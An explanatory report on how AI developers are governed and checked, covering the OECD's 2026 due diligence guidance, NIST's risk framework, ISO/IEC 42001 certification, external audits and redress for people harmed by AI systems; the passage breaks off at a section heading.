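# Internal governance, risk management, external audit and grievance mechanisms for AI developers

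## What AI developers are advised to do, and the terms used

Companies that build AI models get advice on how to run themselves from intergovernmental bodies such as the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies), standards organisations, academic researchers and the AI industry itself. Since 2024 the European Union and several American states have turned parts of this advice into law. The advice is mostly about the company, though some concerns its models. It covers who is responsible for a risk, how that person learns of problems, what the company does before and after a release, who checks from outside, and what happens to people harmed by a system.

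The OECD, in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), makes five requests that recur, in whole or in part, across most of the other texts:

- A company should assign responsibility for risk to particular people, from the board and senior management down to the teams that gather data and build models. Otherwise several teams can know about a hazard while none has the duty, or the authority, to hold back a release.
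- It should open channels through which staff can raise concerns and news of incidents can travel. These guard against a warning that stops at the desk of someone with a deadline.
- It should manage risk by a set procedure, with limits that it fixes in advance. A company that decides case by case will be tempted to move the limit as the launch date approaches.
- It should let people who did not do the work audit it, so that nobody has to rely on the company's own flattering account.
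- It should offer redress, meaning a way to complain and a remedy such as compensation or an apology. Without redress, the cost of a mistake stays with whoever happened to suffer it.

### Developers, deployers and the people affected

A developer is a company that builds and trains an AI model or system; EU law calls it a provider. A deployer is an organisation that uses someone else's system in its own work or products, for example a bank that screens loan applications with software it bought. Affected persons are those whose rights or interests the system affects. The OECD's examples are people whose private data or intellectual property was used in training, workers who label data, employees whom a system monitors, and people who depend on a government service that uses AI. Many affected persons have no contract with the developer or the deployer, and some will never learn that AI was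 involved.

Sources use these terms differently. In the OECD's AI Principles, to deploy a system means to make it available for use, which developers do constantly. The organisation that EU law calls a deployer is closer to what the OECD calls a user. One company can be both developer and deployer, since large developers run their own models in their own products. A customer can also become a developer if it significantly extends the capabilities of an existing frontier model, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art, while legislators have mostly relied on the computing power used in training.

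An organisation's duties depend on which of these labels applies to it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary texts and finds that the frontier AI laws of California and New York place duties only on developers. People affected by an AI system usually deal with its deployer, if they deal with anyone.

### Four kinds of check

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help a novice carry out a cyberattack, or how often it deceives its users. In an audit, the auditor examines an organisation's records, activities, technology and claims, and gives an opinion on whether the claims are accurate and whether the organisation meets the relevant standards. An audit may include evaluations, but it can also involve reading board minutes, interviewing staff and checking that the safeguards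 a company describes exist.

Internal auditors are employees or contractors who report to the board and are independent of the work they review. External auditors belong to an outside body and need non-public information, because without it they can do little more than test the product as a customer could. Brundage and colleagues grade external audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust, using a scale of AI Assurance Levels.

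Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a product or a management system meets a published standard. A management system is the set of documented policies, roles and checks that an organisation uses to run and correct a process. A certificate lets buyers rely on an assessment without reviewing it themselves. The mark of Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, goes on 22 billion products a year, and hardly any buyers read the test reports. This works well enough for products such as kettles, whose design stays the same after testing. But developers change AI systems so often that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate.

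Most of what companies now call outside testing is evaluation. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. Their evaluations were usually one-off and focused far more on models than on how the company made decisions.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses "third party" for outsiders with no commercial ties to the developer, "second party" for contractors the developer hires, and "first party" for the developer itself. An auditor whom the developer selects and pays fits neither of the first two descriptions well, but most proposals for external audit would depend on such auditors, at least at first.

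### From recommendation to statute

The same request to a developer can have very different legal force. Recommendations, such as the OECD's guidance, have the least. Governments have committed to promoting the guidelines behind that guidance, but the OECD keeps it separate from legal liability, and a company that ignores it pays no fine.

A company's own published promise is one step up. In May 2024, around the AI summit in Seoul, 20 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and many developers have since published safety frameworks that describe how they assess and limit severe risks. Google DeepMind's framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need more protection. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for its cyberattack level. These promises are specific enough for outsiders to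 hold a company to them, but the company can rewrite them, and companies have kept their voluntary commitments unevenly.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce certain risks, and the accompanying Code of Practice sets out how they can do so. Signing the code is voluntary and helps a developer show that it complies with the Act, but a developer that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance some other way.

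California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers that don't comply face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

A voluntary measure can later become law. Safety frameworks, for example, began as voluntary documents and are now compulsory in California. CSIS found four measures in all nine texts it compared: having a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risk and reducing risk. It also found that the state bills that became law were modest and matched what the industry already did, while more demanding bills failed. So far, then, legislators have mostly required what leading developers had already said they would do.

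Requirements for independent audits have been harder to pass. Draft laws in California and New York would have required developers to use outside evaluators, but legislators removed that requirement from both, and developers there need only disclose whether they used one. Illinois does require outside evaluation, under SB 315. Redress is not among the measures that CSIS found to be common.

Guidance that is not legally binding may still have legal consequences. Nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care in releasing or using a frontier model, and a court deciding a negligence claim may well look at what recognised guidance recommended. Brundage and colleagues similarly tell companies that build on frontier models that a credible audit gives them evidence to point to if a decision later turns out badly.

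### Three older traditions

Almost all of this advice comes from three other fields, which developed separately and define risk differently.

Corporate risk control and financial audit treat the main risk as loss to the company and its investors. Modern auditing took shape in the nineteenth century, when foreign investors in American railroads wanted someone independent to check the books. Today's internal controls and audit committees come from this field, as does the three lines model, which divides risk work among those who build, those who oversee risk, and internal auditors. ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, treats risk as something that can bring gains as well as losses, which suits a business weighing a venture. The best-known warning about paid auditors is the case of Arthur Andersen, which was earning about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27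 million for consulting before Enron collapsed in scandal. The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which set up a body to inspect auditors. According to Brundage and colleagues, that body's inspectors still find too much box-ticking, and the public still believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, though auditors have never promised this.

Product and industrial safety is mainly concerned with accidents. Regulators often acted only after people had died. The United States, for example, made approval of new medicines compulsory after a sulfanilamide preparation killed more than 100 people in 1937. Hazard analysis, the reporting of near misses, independent test laboratories and the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe, all come from this field. The EU AI Act also belongs to it, and defines risk as the combination of the probability of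 harm and its severity. Aviation has an exceptional safety record, but two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. By the time Boeing built the aircraft, the American regulator had delegated so much that the company certified 96 per cent of the parts itself. In internal surveys of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure from management and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

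The field of business and human rights focuses on harm to people, whether or not that harm also affects the company. The OECD calls this an "outward-facing" approach to risk. It extends to harm that a company contributes to, or is directly linked to, through its suppliers and customers. The field's founding texts are the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, which their drafters aligned in 2011. Its main procedure is due diligence, by which a company finds, prevents and accounts for such harm. The last of the OECD's six due diligence steps is remediation.

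The traditions differ most visibly on that last step, remediation. The OECD cross-references its guidance to other frameworks, and it lists 18 with provisions related to policies and management systems but only 7 with provisions related to remediation. The EU AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST and the ISO/IEC 42001 standard for AI management systems appear only on the longer list. The count is rough (the AI Act does let people complain to a market surveillance authority), but the difference is large. In its response to the OECD's text, *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the civil society network OECD Watch regrets that the final version fails to identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment.

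People from different fields may judge the same case differently. Suppose a recruiter's software, built on a developer's model, wrongly rejects several hundred disabled applicants, none of whom finds out why. Someone trained in corporate risk control may see a small chance of a lawsuit, while a safety engineer may see an error rate to reduce. In the human rights tradition, the harm has already happened, and a company that caused or contributed to it should help put it right. The case would not meet the definitions of catastrophic risk in the American frontier AI laws. According to CSIS, those thresholds are more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

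### Who holds the information

All five requests face the same difficulty. The developer holds most of the information about its own risks, including the test results, the training data, the incident logs and the arguments before a release. Outsiders can either trust the developer's account of this information or obtain some way to check it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is the best-known statement of the problem. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, and it was published in June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues sum up their approach as "trust but verify". They advise policymakers to draw on developers' expertise, since nobody else knows the models as well, and to ensure that someone independent can check developers' claims.

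The case for verifying rests largely on history. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they funded public statements stressing uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. These cases show that a company can hold accurate knowledge of a serious danger for decades without the public benefiting from it. Two chosen cases cannot show how often companies behave like this, and Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

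Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of a technology so new and widely used, and that thousands of outside researchers with different backgrounds will find problems that an internal team misses. Some developers have made this work harder than necessary, with terms of service that threaten to ban researchers who probe for flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a legal safe harbour for such work.

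Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens after release. Some of the fall may be because the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored companies such as DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

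Publishing everything would not solve the problem, since some details would help attackers or competitors and others mean little without expert interpretation. This is the main argument for auditors who see confidential material and publish only their conclusions. The public then has to trust the auditor, and that trust can be misplaced, as it was by Enron's investors. People who have been harmed are in an even weaker position. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that transparency by itself does not repair harm, and a rejected job applicant who does not know that a model was involved has no reason to complain about it.

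## The OECD's due diligence guidance for AI companies

The OECD's Digital Policy Committee and Investment Committee approved the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 26 January 2026. The OECD released it at the India AI Impact Summit the following month, on 19 February according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. According to the OECD, all its member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance. More than 100 people from governments, companies, unions and civil society sat on the expert group behind it, and the bodies that represent business, labour and civil society at the OECD gave feedback. This broad agreement gives the guidance its authority and probably explains some of its vagueness.

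The guidance combines two older OECD documents, the AI Principles, which describe what makes AI trustworthy, and the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which describe how companies should behave wherever they operate. The six-step procedure comes from those guidelines. The OECD published a general version in 2018 and has also written guidance for minerals and farm products, where a company at the end of a long supply chain has to find out about harm that other firms caused. An AI developer is in a similar position, since it may buy labelled data from contractors it has never visited and sell its model to customers whose work it cannot see.

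The guidance is voluntary. The OECD tells companies to obey domestic law first, notes that its recommendations may go further than the law, and warns against treating the guidance as a "blueprint for compliance". Anyone can still put outside pressure on a company by bringing a case against it under the guidelines to a National Contact Point, a government-backed office that offers mediation.

### Who the guidance covers

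The OECD sorts companies by what they do:

- Group 1 supplies what AI development needs. It includes data-labelling firms, cloud providers and chip makers, and also banks and venture capital funds.
- Group 2 designs, builds, adapts, tests, releases or operates AI systems. Releasing open-source software counts, and so can modifying someone else's model and releasing it again.
- Group 3 uses AI in its own operations, products or services, as a bank or a manufacturer might.

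Developers belong in Group 2, and deployers are mostly in Group 3. The groups overlap, so a large developer that runs data centres and screens job applicants with its own model would belong to all of them and should look for harm in each role. Most of the OECD's examples concern Group 2. Smaller companies have the same responsibilities, but the OECD expects simpler procedures from them and suggests that they pool resources.

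### What a developer should do

The six steps are to build responsible conduct into policies and management, identify harm, stop or reduce it, track results, communicate them, and provide remedy. A company should work on all six at once and keep repeating them. Under each step, the OECD states in a sentence or two what it expects, then adds "practical examples" that a company may adapt or leave out. Nearly all the specific advice, including that on boards, thresholds and audits, is in these examples. A company could therefore skip many of them and still fairly claim to follow the guidance.

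Step 1 deals with the company's own organisation. The OECD suggests that the board answer for responsible AI in general, that senior managers oversee due diligence, and that the staff whose decisions most affect the risk carry it out. The company should write down these roles and the lines of communication between them, and make sure staff know them. It should also give units outside the development team a way to pass on what they know. A salesperson, for example, may be the first to hear what a customer really wants a product for.

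The company should also set risk-tolerance thresholds that sort risks into low, medium and high by severity and likelihood. These thresholds determine when it must respond or investigate further. The OECD proposes no values for them, so a company could follow its advice and still set them so high that no risk ever reached them. Google DeepMind's critical capability levels at least describe the abilities that would call for more protection.

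The OECD recommends a complaint or whistleblower procedure for staff, which can be one the company already has. It also recommends systems for monitoring and responding to incidents, contingency plans, and a process for retiring an AI system safely. It suggests tying staff evaluations to these policies, so that managers with launch deadlines have some reason to follow them. Step 1 also covers suppliers and customers. A company can screen them before doing business with them, and it should check whether its own purchasing makes good conduct harder. For instance, a developer that wants a large dataset labelled in a week at the lowest price leaves the supplier little room to treat its workers decently.

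In Step 2, the company looks for harm. It can start with a short questionnaire for every new AI system and investigate further only where the answers suggest high risk. Relevant factors include the type of customer, the country and any misuse the company could reasonably foresee. The OECD lists uses that other frameworks treat as potentially high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, exam marking, criminal sentencing, asylum decisions, mental health advice, and anything that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to develop. When it investigates further, the company should review test results and consult outside experts and the people the system may affect, both before and during a project. It can screen sales in the same way, holding any that meet its high-risk criteria until someone has checked them.

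Step 3 contains the most technical advice. A developer that is not confident it can train a safe model at the planned scale could train a smaller one first. It should protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, guard against insiders, and consider releasing the system gradually as evidence about its risks comes in. Before release, it should write a response plan that specifies who is on the response team, what each member may decide, which measures are automatic and how far the plan is binding. Where severe harm is occurring, or significant harm is imminent, the OECD wants the company to stop developing and deploying the system until it can manage the risk. The company should test a suspended system extensively, ideally with outsiders involved, before returning it to service, and in extreme cases it may never do so.

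Step 4 is to check whether these measures worked, for example through periodic reviews or audits. The OECD lets the company choose internal or third-party reviewers, and suggests communicating the results "at relevant levels within the organisation". This is a much weaker check than the external audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, because a company can meet it with an internal review that it never shares outside the company.

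Under Step 5, the company should publish its policies, the significant risks it found, how it ranked them, what it did about them and how it deals with serious incidents. In a note that limits this considerably, the OECD says it does not expect companies to disclose information that may endanger their competitive position, unless investors need it. The OECD makes no such exception for people harmed by a system. It does want companies to give them relevant information promptly and in a usable form, but it doesn't say what should happen when that information is commercially sensitive.

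### Causing, contributing and being linked

How much a company should do about a particular harm depends on how closely it is involved, which it assesses in Step 2. The OECD distinguishes three degrees of involvement.

| Involvement | Meaning | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | The company's own activities produce the harm. | Stop or prevent the harm, and remedy any that has occurred. |
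| Contributing | The company's activities combine with those of others to produce the harm, or they cause, facilitate or encourage someone else to do it. Minor or trivial contributions don't count. | Stop or prevent its contribution, remedy that contribution, and use its leverage to reduce the remaining risk. |
| Directly linked | A business partner does the harm, and the harm is connected with the company's products, services or operations. | Use its leverage to get the partner to prevent or reduce the harm, and to provide or cooperate in remedy. |

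Leverage is the ability to change what another company does. A developer can write conditions into a contract or make future orders depend on good conduct. After a sale, it can withhold updates, customer support or access to the servers the system runs on. Ending the relationship is a last resort, and the OECD admits it may be impossible where only a few companies supply something essential, such as general-purpose models or advanced chips.

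One of the OECD's worked examples concerns a fictional Company X, which develops and sells worker-monitoring software. The software collects data from cameras, email, work laptops and internal messaging. It can flag fatigue, aggression towards colleagues, misuse of company data and frequent negative remarks about the employer. Company A, which has reportedly paid fines for unlawful union busting and for monitoring workers without their informed consent, buys the software for a distribution warehouse. It then uses the software's analysis of employees' attitudes in deciding to dismiss those it believes are organising a union.

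Company A causes this harm. The OECD concludes that X contributes to it because X designed a system whose intended use was likely to do harm, did not build in sufficient safeguards, and sold the system to a customer whose record made the harm more likely. X should therefore stop contributing, help remedy its share of the damage, and press A to change. The OECD offers no method for determining X's share.

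In a variant of the case, X gives an academic institution access to the same software for a study of worker productivity. The institution also uses it to monitor its own employees without their informed consent. The OECD holds that X did not substantially facilitate the harm, because the institution's reported use was unlikely to cause harm and nothing suggested it was a high-risk customer. The software presumably lacks the same safeguards in both cases, so the outcome depends on what X knew, or could have found out, about the customer.

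This gives developers a good reason to check their customers, but the OECD's argument is not entirely convincing. The OECD uses "intended use" in two senses. In Company A's case it means the purpose for which X designed the system, and in the institution's case the purpose the customer stated. An employer with access to staff-monitoring software might predictably try it on its own staff, and under Step 2 companies are supposed to consider foreseeable misuse. X would probably still be directly linked to the harm, though the OECD does not say so. If so, X should press the institution to stop and make amends, but would owe the employees nothing itself.

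A company's involvement can also change over time. In another example, Company Y is building a system to detect skin cancer and buys its training images from Company B. B's workers label thousands of images, some graphic, and many report damage to their mental health, but B offers them no support. Y is directly linked to this harm. If Y keeps buying from B and does nothing, it may come to contribute to the harm, and would then share responsibility for remedying it.

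None of the examples covers a customer's misuse of a general-purpose model, the situation large developers face most often. X sells a product with one evident purpose and can look into each buyer, but a developer with thousands of business customers, who use its model for everything from homework help to recruitment, may have no record of what most of them use it for. The OECD says such a company should identify the general areas where harm is most significant and concentrate on those. This is a sensible way to allocate effort, but it doesn't settle whether the developer contributed to the harm when one of those customers unfairly rejects job applicants.

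### Deciding which risks come first

Companies that cannot deal with every risk at once have to rank them. In the OECD's scheme, the significance of a harm depends on its likelihood and its severity, and severity has three components:

- Scale is the gravity of the harm. The OECD's examples include an AI system that determines the length of prison sentences.
- Scope is its reach, such as the number of people affected. In one example, biased recommendations in a welfare system lead to the cancellation of aid for thousands of families.
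- Irremediability is the extent to which nobody can restore the situation that existed before. The example is a chatbot that recommends self-harm to a user.

A company can estimate likelihood from experience with similar systems or from its own data, for instance if 20 per cent of a chatbot's users report that it has shared violent content with them.

The OECD gives no formula or weights, and the factors can favor prioritizing different harms. In these examples, the welfare system harms far more people than the chatbot, but the death in the chatbot case can't be reversed. The government can reinstate the welfare payments, though it can't undo everything a family went through without them. When one risk is severe but unlikely and another is mild but likely, the OECD expects the developer to show that it is monitoring both and can respond to whichever it "considers most significant at that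 time". The developer thus makes the decision itself, but the OECD says that, as safeguards, it should consult the people affected, explain its criteria publicly and set targets with dates. Once it has dealt with the most significant harms, it should move on to the others.

### Remedy, and the gap in the OECD's tables

Step 6 applies to companies that have caused or contributed to harm. Its aim is to restore people, where possible, to the situation they would be in if the harm had never happened. The OECD lists five forms of remedy, which a company can combine. The dismissed warehouse workers in the Company X case can serve to illustrate them:

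- Restitution restores the person's earlier position. Company A could give the workers their jobs back.
- Compensation is money for harm that someone can put a price on, such as the wages they lost.
- Rehabilitation means medical or psychological care, and legal or social services.
- Satisfaction covers acknowledgement of the facts and apologies. It also covers fines and prison sentences for those responsible, which only the state can impose.
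- Guarantees of non-repetition are measures to prevent the same harm in future. Company X could remove the feature that flags negative remarks, or withdraw the system altogether.

People may obtain remedies directly from the company, through the courts, through public bodies such as an ombudsman, or through a private grievance mechanism. For private mechanisms, the OECD refers companies to the UN's effectiveness criteria. It also mentions algorithmic audits by independent panels, but offers little other practical advice on remediation. The guidance gives 16 practical examples for internal management systems and two for remediation, neither of which covers how to run a complaints process or how quickly to respond.

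The OECD says its guidance closes gaps in other frameworks, particularly on remediation and on consulting the people affected. The guidance's tables of related provisions, one for each due diligence step, seem to support this.

| Step | Entries in the OECD's table | EU AI Act provisions cited | Parts of NIST's framework cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Policies and management | 18 | Articles 9 and 17 | Govern |
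| 2. Identifying harm | 18 | Articles 9 and 55 | Govern, Map |
| 3. Stopping and reducing harm | 17 | Articles 9, 50 and 55 | Map, Manage |
| 4. Tracking results | 15 | Articles 9, 55, 60 and 72 | Measure |
| 5. Communicating | 17 | Articles 13, 53 and 55 | Manage |
| 6. Remediation | 7 | None | None |

The last table also leaves out ISO/IEC 42001 and the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 countries drew up for developers of advanced AI. The seven remaining entries include the UN Guiding Principles and the EU's corporate due diligence directive and Digital Services Act.

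These omissions are weaker evidence than they appear, because a text can deal with complaints or remedy and still be absent from the remediation table under Step 6. The OECD itself cautions that the tables are not "an equivalency framework", and their contents are uneven. HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing the impact of AI on human rights, has a component called "Access to Remedies", but the OECD cites that component under Step 3 and leaves HUDERIA out of Step 6. The complaints procedure in the EU's due diligence directive appears under Step 4, in a table where another row is missing the name of its framework. The AI Act provides a route for complaints to an authority but is also absent from the remediation table.

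A complaint may not lead to a remedy, however. An authority may order the company to change its system while the person who complained remains out of a job. The OECD's glossary describes the relevant part of NIST's framework as plans to "respond to, recover from, and communicate about incidents or events". A developer could do all of this by restoring its service and informing its customers, without compensating anyone it had harmed. The gap looks real if remedy means restoring the injured person's position. It is smaller if remedy means only having somewhere to complain, and the tables are then a poor guide to its size.

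### Objections to a guide without a list of risks

The OECD calls its approach "risk-agnostic". The guidance gives companies a procedure for finding risks, but doesn't list the harms AI does or the measures to take against each. This most disappointed OECD Watch, which had worked for two years to get a stronger text and wanted detailed examples of harm to human rights, workers, the environment and competition. It also objects that the OECD does not single out governments as users of AI, or repressive regimes as potential abusers of it. In its view, the OECD should also have stated explicitly that other standards are weak on remedy, instead of only implying it. OECD Watch still recommends that campaigners use the guidance, mainly because it applies all six steps to AI and gives affected people a role in each.

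Trade unions made a similar complaint on the day of publication. TUAC, the committee that represents unions at the OECD, writes in *Risk agnostic approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* that it had supported the project from the outset and had expected concrete actions on risks to workers, with clear examples. The text of the guidance partly supports the complaint. It discusses workers throughout, including in the cases of Company X and Company Y, repeatedly advises consulting unions, and suggests that employers using AI set up grievance mechanisms for the staff it affects. But one of the "practical examples" for developers, about the people who label training data, consists only of the remark that risks "might also be linked to data enrichment services" and recommends no action.

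In *Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, Linis-Dinco, writing for the Manushya Foundation, which works on digital rights, objects more fundamentally to classing human rights violations as risks at all. Linis-Dinco argues that this puts them alongside manageable business uncertainties and turns violations into probabilities. The OECD guidance partly answers this objection, because it defines risk in terms of harm to people, not to the business, and treats harm that has already happened separately, as something to remedy. But it also describes due diligence as "a standard of improvement" and does not expect companies to resolve every harm immediately, so the objection could still seem reasonable to someone whose case a company ranks as a low priority.

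The OECD wants its guidance to be flexible partly so that it stays useful as risks and policy change. A fixed list of harms from early 2026 would already be out of date, and it might also encourage companies to check the listed harms and stop looking for others. Because national rules on AI differ, a common procedure is also easier for dozens of governments and their business advisers to accept than a common list of harms. The OECD adds that companies face a growing number of overlapping frameworks and need one that helps them navigate the others. It also argues that responsible companies will win the trust of investors and customers and gain a competitive edge, but it offers no figures for this.

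These arguments are better reasons for keeping a catalogue of risks out of the core text than for having no catalogue at all. The OECD could publish lists of risks separately and revise them as often as needed, and it has planned something similar.

### Uptake

The OECD planned an online tool, due in mid-2026, to help companies learn about AI risks and compare national frameworks with the guidance. It intended to update the tool through consultation and research. According to OECD Watch, the tool would include models of how to apply the guidance to specific risks and types of user, and the network planned to push for it to cover the most serious risks first. The tool could include much of what critics found missing from the guidance.

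Professional bodies and advisers have helped to spread the guidance. The OECD has a Korean edition, produced with the arbitration body KCAB. ICSI, India's institute of company secretaries, has summarised the text, and the American consultancy G&A Institute recommends it to companies as a "high-level reference". This shows that advisers are reading the guidance, but evidence that developers have changed what they do would have to come from their own disclosures under Step 5 or from someone with access to their records.

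Some older evidence bears on whether voluntary outside pressure like this can influence companies. From 2022, a coalition of investors approached 44 of 150 technology companies, focusing on those with no public AI principles. The OECD reports that this helped push 14 more companies to announce principles by 2023, bringing the total to 47 of the 150.

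## NIST's risk framework and the ISO/IEC 42001 standard

The OECD tells companies to set thresholds and rank their risks, but leaves most of the method to them. Two older texts, both from 2023, cover the method in more detail. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, published the AI Risk Management Framework. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard ISO/IEC 42001. Both texts are voluntary and meant for any organisation that builds or uses AI. A company can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, but NIST offers no certificate, so a company that claims to follow its framework is usually vouching for itself.

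### The four functions

The central part of the framework, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), consists of 72 short statements called subcategories. Each describes something a company should have in place, and NIST sorts them into four functions:

- Govern concerns the organisation. Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk (Govern 2.3), the company keeps an inventory of its AI systems (Govern 1.6), and it has a procedure for retiring them safely (Govern 1.7).
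- Map concerns what a system is for and whom it could affect. The company documents the intended uses and settings (Map 1.1), decides how much risk it will tolerate (Map 1.5), and estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact (Map 5.1).
- Measure concerns testing. The company records any risks it will not or cannot measure (Measure 1.1), brings in assessors who did not build the system (Measure 1.3), and shows that the remaining risk is within its tolerance and that the system can fail safely (Measure 2.6).
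- Manage concerns what to do about the results. The company decides whether to go ahead at all (Manage 1.1), chooses a response to each high-priority risk (Manage 1.3), and makes someone responsible for switching off a system that departs from its intended use (Manage 2.4).

NIST expects most companies to set up Govern first, move on to Map, and then go back and forth between the functions for as long as the system exists. A company may adopt only some of the subcategories, since NIST does not treat them as a checklist. Two companies that both "use the NIST framework" may therefore share few practices.

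Measure 2.6 is the closest the framework comes to a safety test for release, but its result depends on the risk tolerance the company chose under Map 1.5. NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Like the OECD, NIST says development and deployment should stop where severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, and it adds cases where catastrophic risks are present. Neither body sets a numerical threshold for these cases.

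The framework also includes provisions for people harmed by a system, although the OECD leaves them out of its table on remediation. Under Measure 3.3, a company sets up ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes. Under Manage 4.3, it tells affected communities about incidents and errors. None of the 72 subcategories includes compensation.

### The generative AI profile and the coming revision

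A profile adapts the framework to one technology or sector. In July 2024, NIST released a profile for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The online reference page *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* lists the 12 risks the profile covers, including confabulation (false statements presented as fact), help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, leaks of private data, and problems caused by other firms' components. NIST suggests actions for these risks under the framework's existing subcategories. Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance* reprints the profile, whose four main concerns are governance, the origin of content, testing before release, and disclosure of incidents. The profile gives developers more specific advice than the framework does, but it sets no limit on how often a model may confabulate.

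The framework is now under revision, partly for political reasons. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) now carries a notice about this. The instruction could affect passages such as the category on workforce diversity (Govern 3) and the subcategory on the environmental impact of training models (Measure 2.12). NIST has not announced what else it will change. It is also extending the framework to new fields. In April 2026 it published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

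### ISO/IEC 42001 as a management system

ISO's *Information technology* (2023), the text of the standard, is stricter in form than NIST's framework. NIST describes outcomes, while ISO states what an organisation "shall" do, and a company that wants to conform must meet the requirements of clauses 4 to 10. ISO's standards for quality and information security use the same clause structure, so a company that already follows one of them can extend its existing procedures to cover AI.

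Clause 4 of ISO/IEC 42001 has the company identify its role, the people and organisations with a stake in its AI, and the parts of its business that the management system will cover. Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6 covers planning, including the risk work, and clause 7 covers staff, skills and documents. The company carries out its plans under clause 8 and monitors the results under clause 9, which also requires internal audits and a management review of the system. Clause 10 requires the company to correct any problems it finds and remove their causes.

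Clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42001 contains most of what is relevant to safety. The company sets criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, then identifies its risks, estimates their consequences and likelihood, and compares the results with the criteria. It chooses how to treat the risks and writes a treatment plan. A designated manager must approve the plan and the remaining risk.

Like ISO 31000, the standard counts gains as well as losses as risk, and the risk assessment identifies whatever might help or hinder the company's own AI objectives. A separate AI system impact assessment covers the possible consequences of a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse for individuals, groups and societies. The company must take the results into account in its risk assessment but need not publish them. It can share them, where appropriate, with interested parties that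 it defines itself.

Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to the reference page *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*. A control is any measure that keeps a risk in check or changes it. The controls cover matters such as data quality, event logs, human oversight and relations with suppliers, according to Standards Australia's summary *Spotlight on* (2025).

A company does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It compares its own measures with the list to check that it has missed nothing necessary, then writes a statement of applicability, which records the controls it needs and its reasons for including or leaving out each one. A company may leave out a control that it judged unnecessary in its risk assessment. This is reasonable for a firm that, say, buys no outside data, but it also means that a company can use a poor risk assessment to justify a short list of controls,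 and an auditor who reads only the statement may not notice that the assessment was poor.

### How certification works, and who has a certificate

ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, so a company hires a certification body. The certifier normally reads the company's documents first, then interviews staff and samples records to check that staff follow the documented procedures. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. A national accreditation body checks the certifier. In the United States this is usually the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). In September 2024, Schellman (2024) announced that it was the first certifier ANAB had accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. The online guide *ISO/IEC 42001* describes a later companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, which sets common rules for certifiers on auditors' competence and the time an audit should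 take.

Certificates have spread quickly among large developers. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders. What the certificates cover varies:

- Microsoft announced one for Azure AI Foundry Models, through which customers use AI models on its cloud, and for Security Copilot, a cybersecurity assistant. The certifier was Mastermind.
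- IBM's applies to the management system for its open-source Granite language models, as Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*.
- Anthropic obtained its certificate from Schellman and presents it as support for its wider safety work, including its own safety framework. A public register, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), has carried the company's entry since October 2025.

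The scope of a certificate affects which executives the audit covers, as well as which products. Where a management system covers only part of a company, ISO defines "top management" as the people who run that part. A cloud division could therefore conform to the standard while the executives who decide when to train the next frontier model remain outside the audit.

### A worked risk entry

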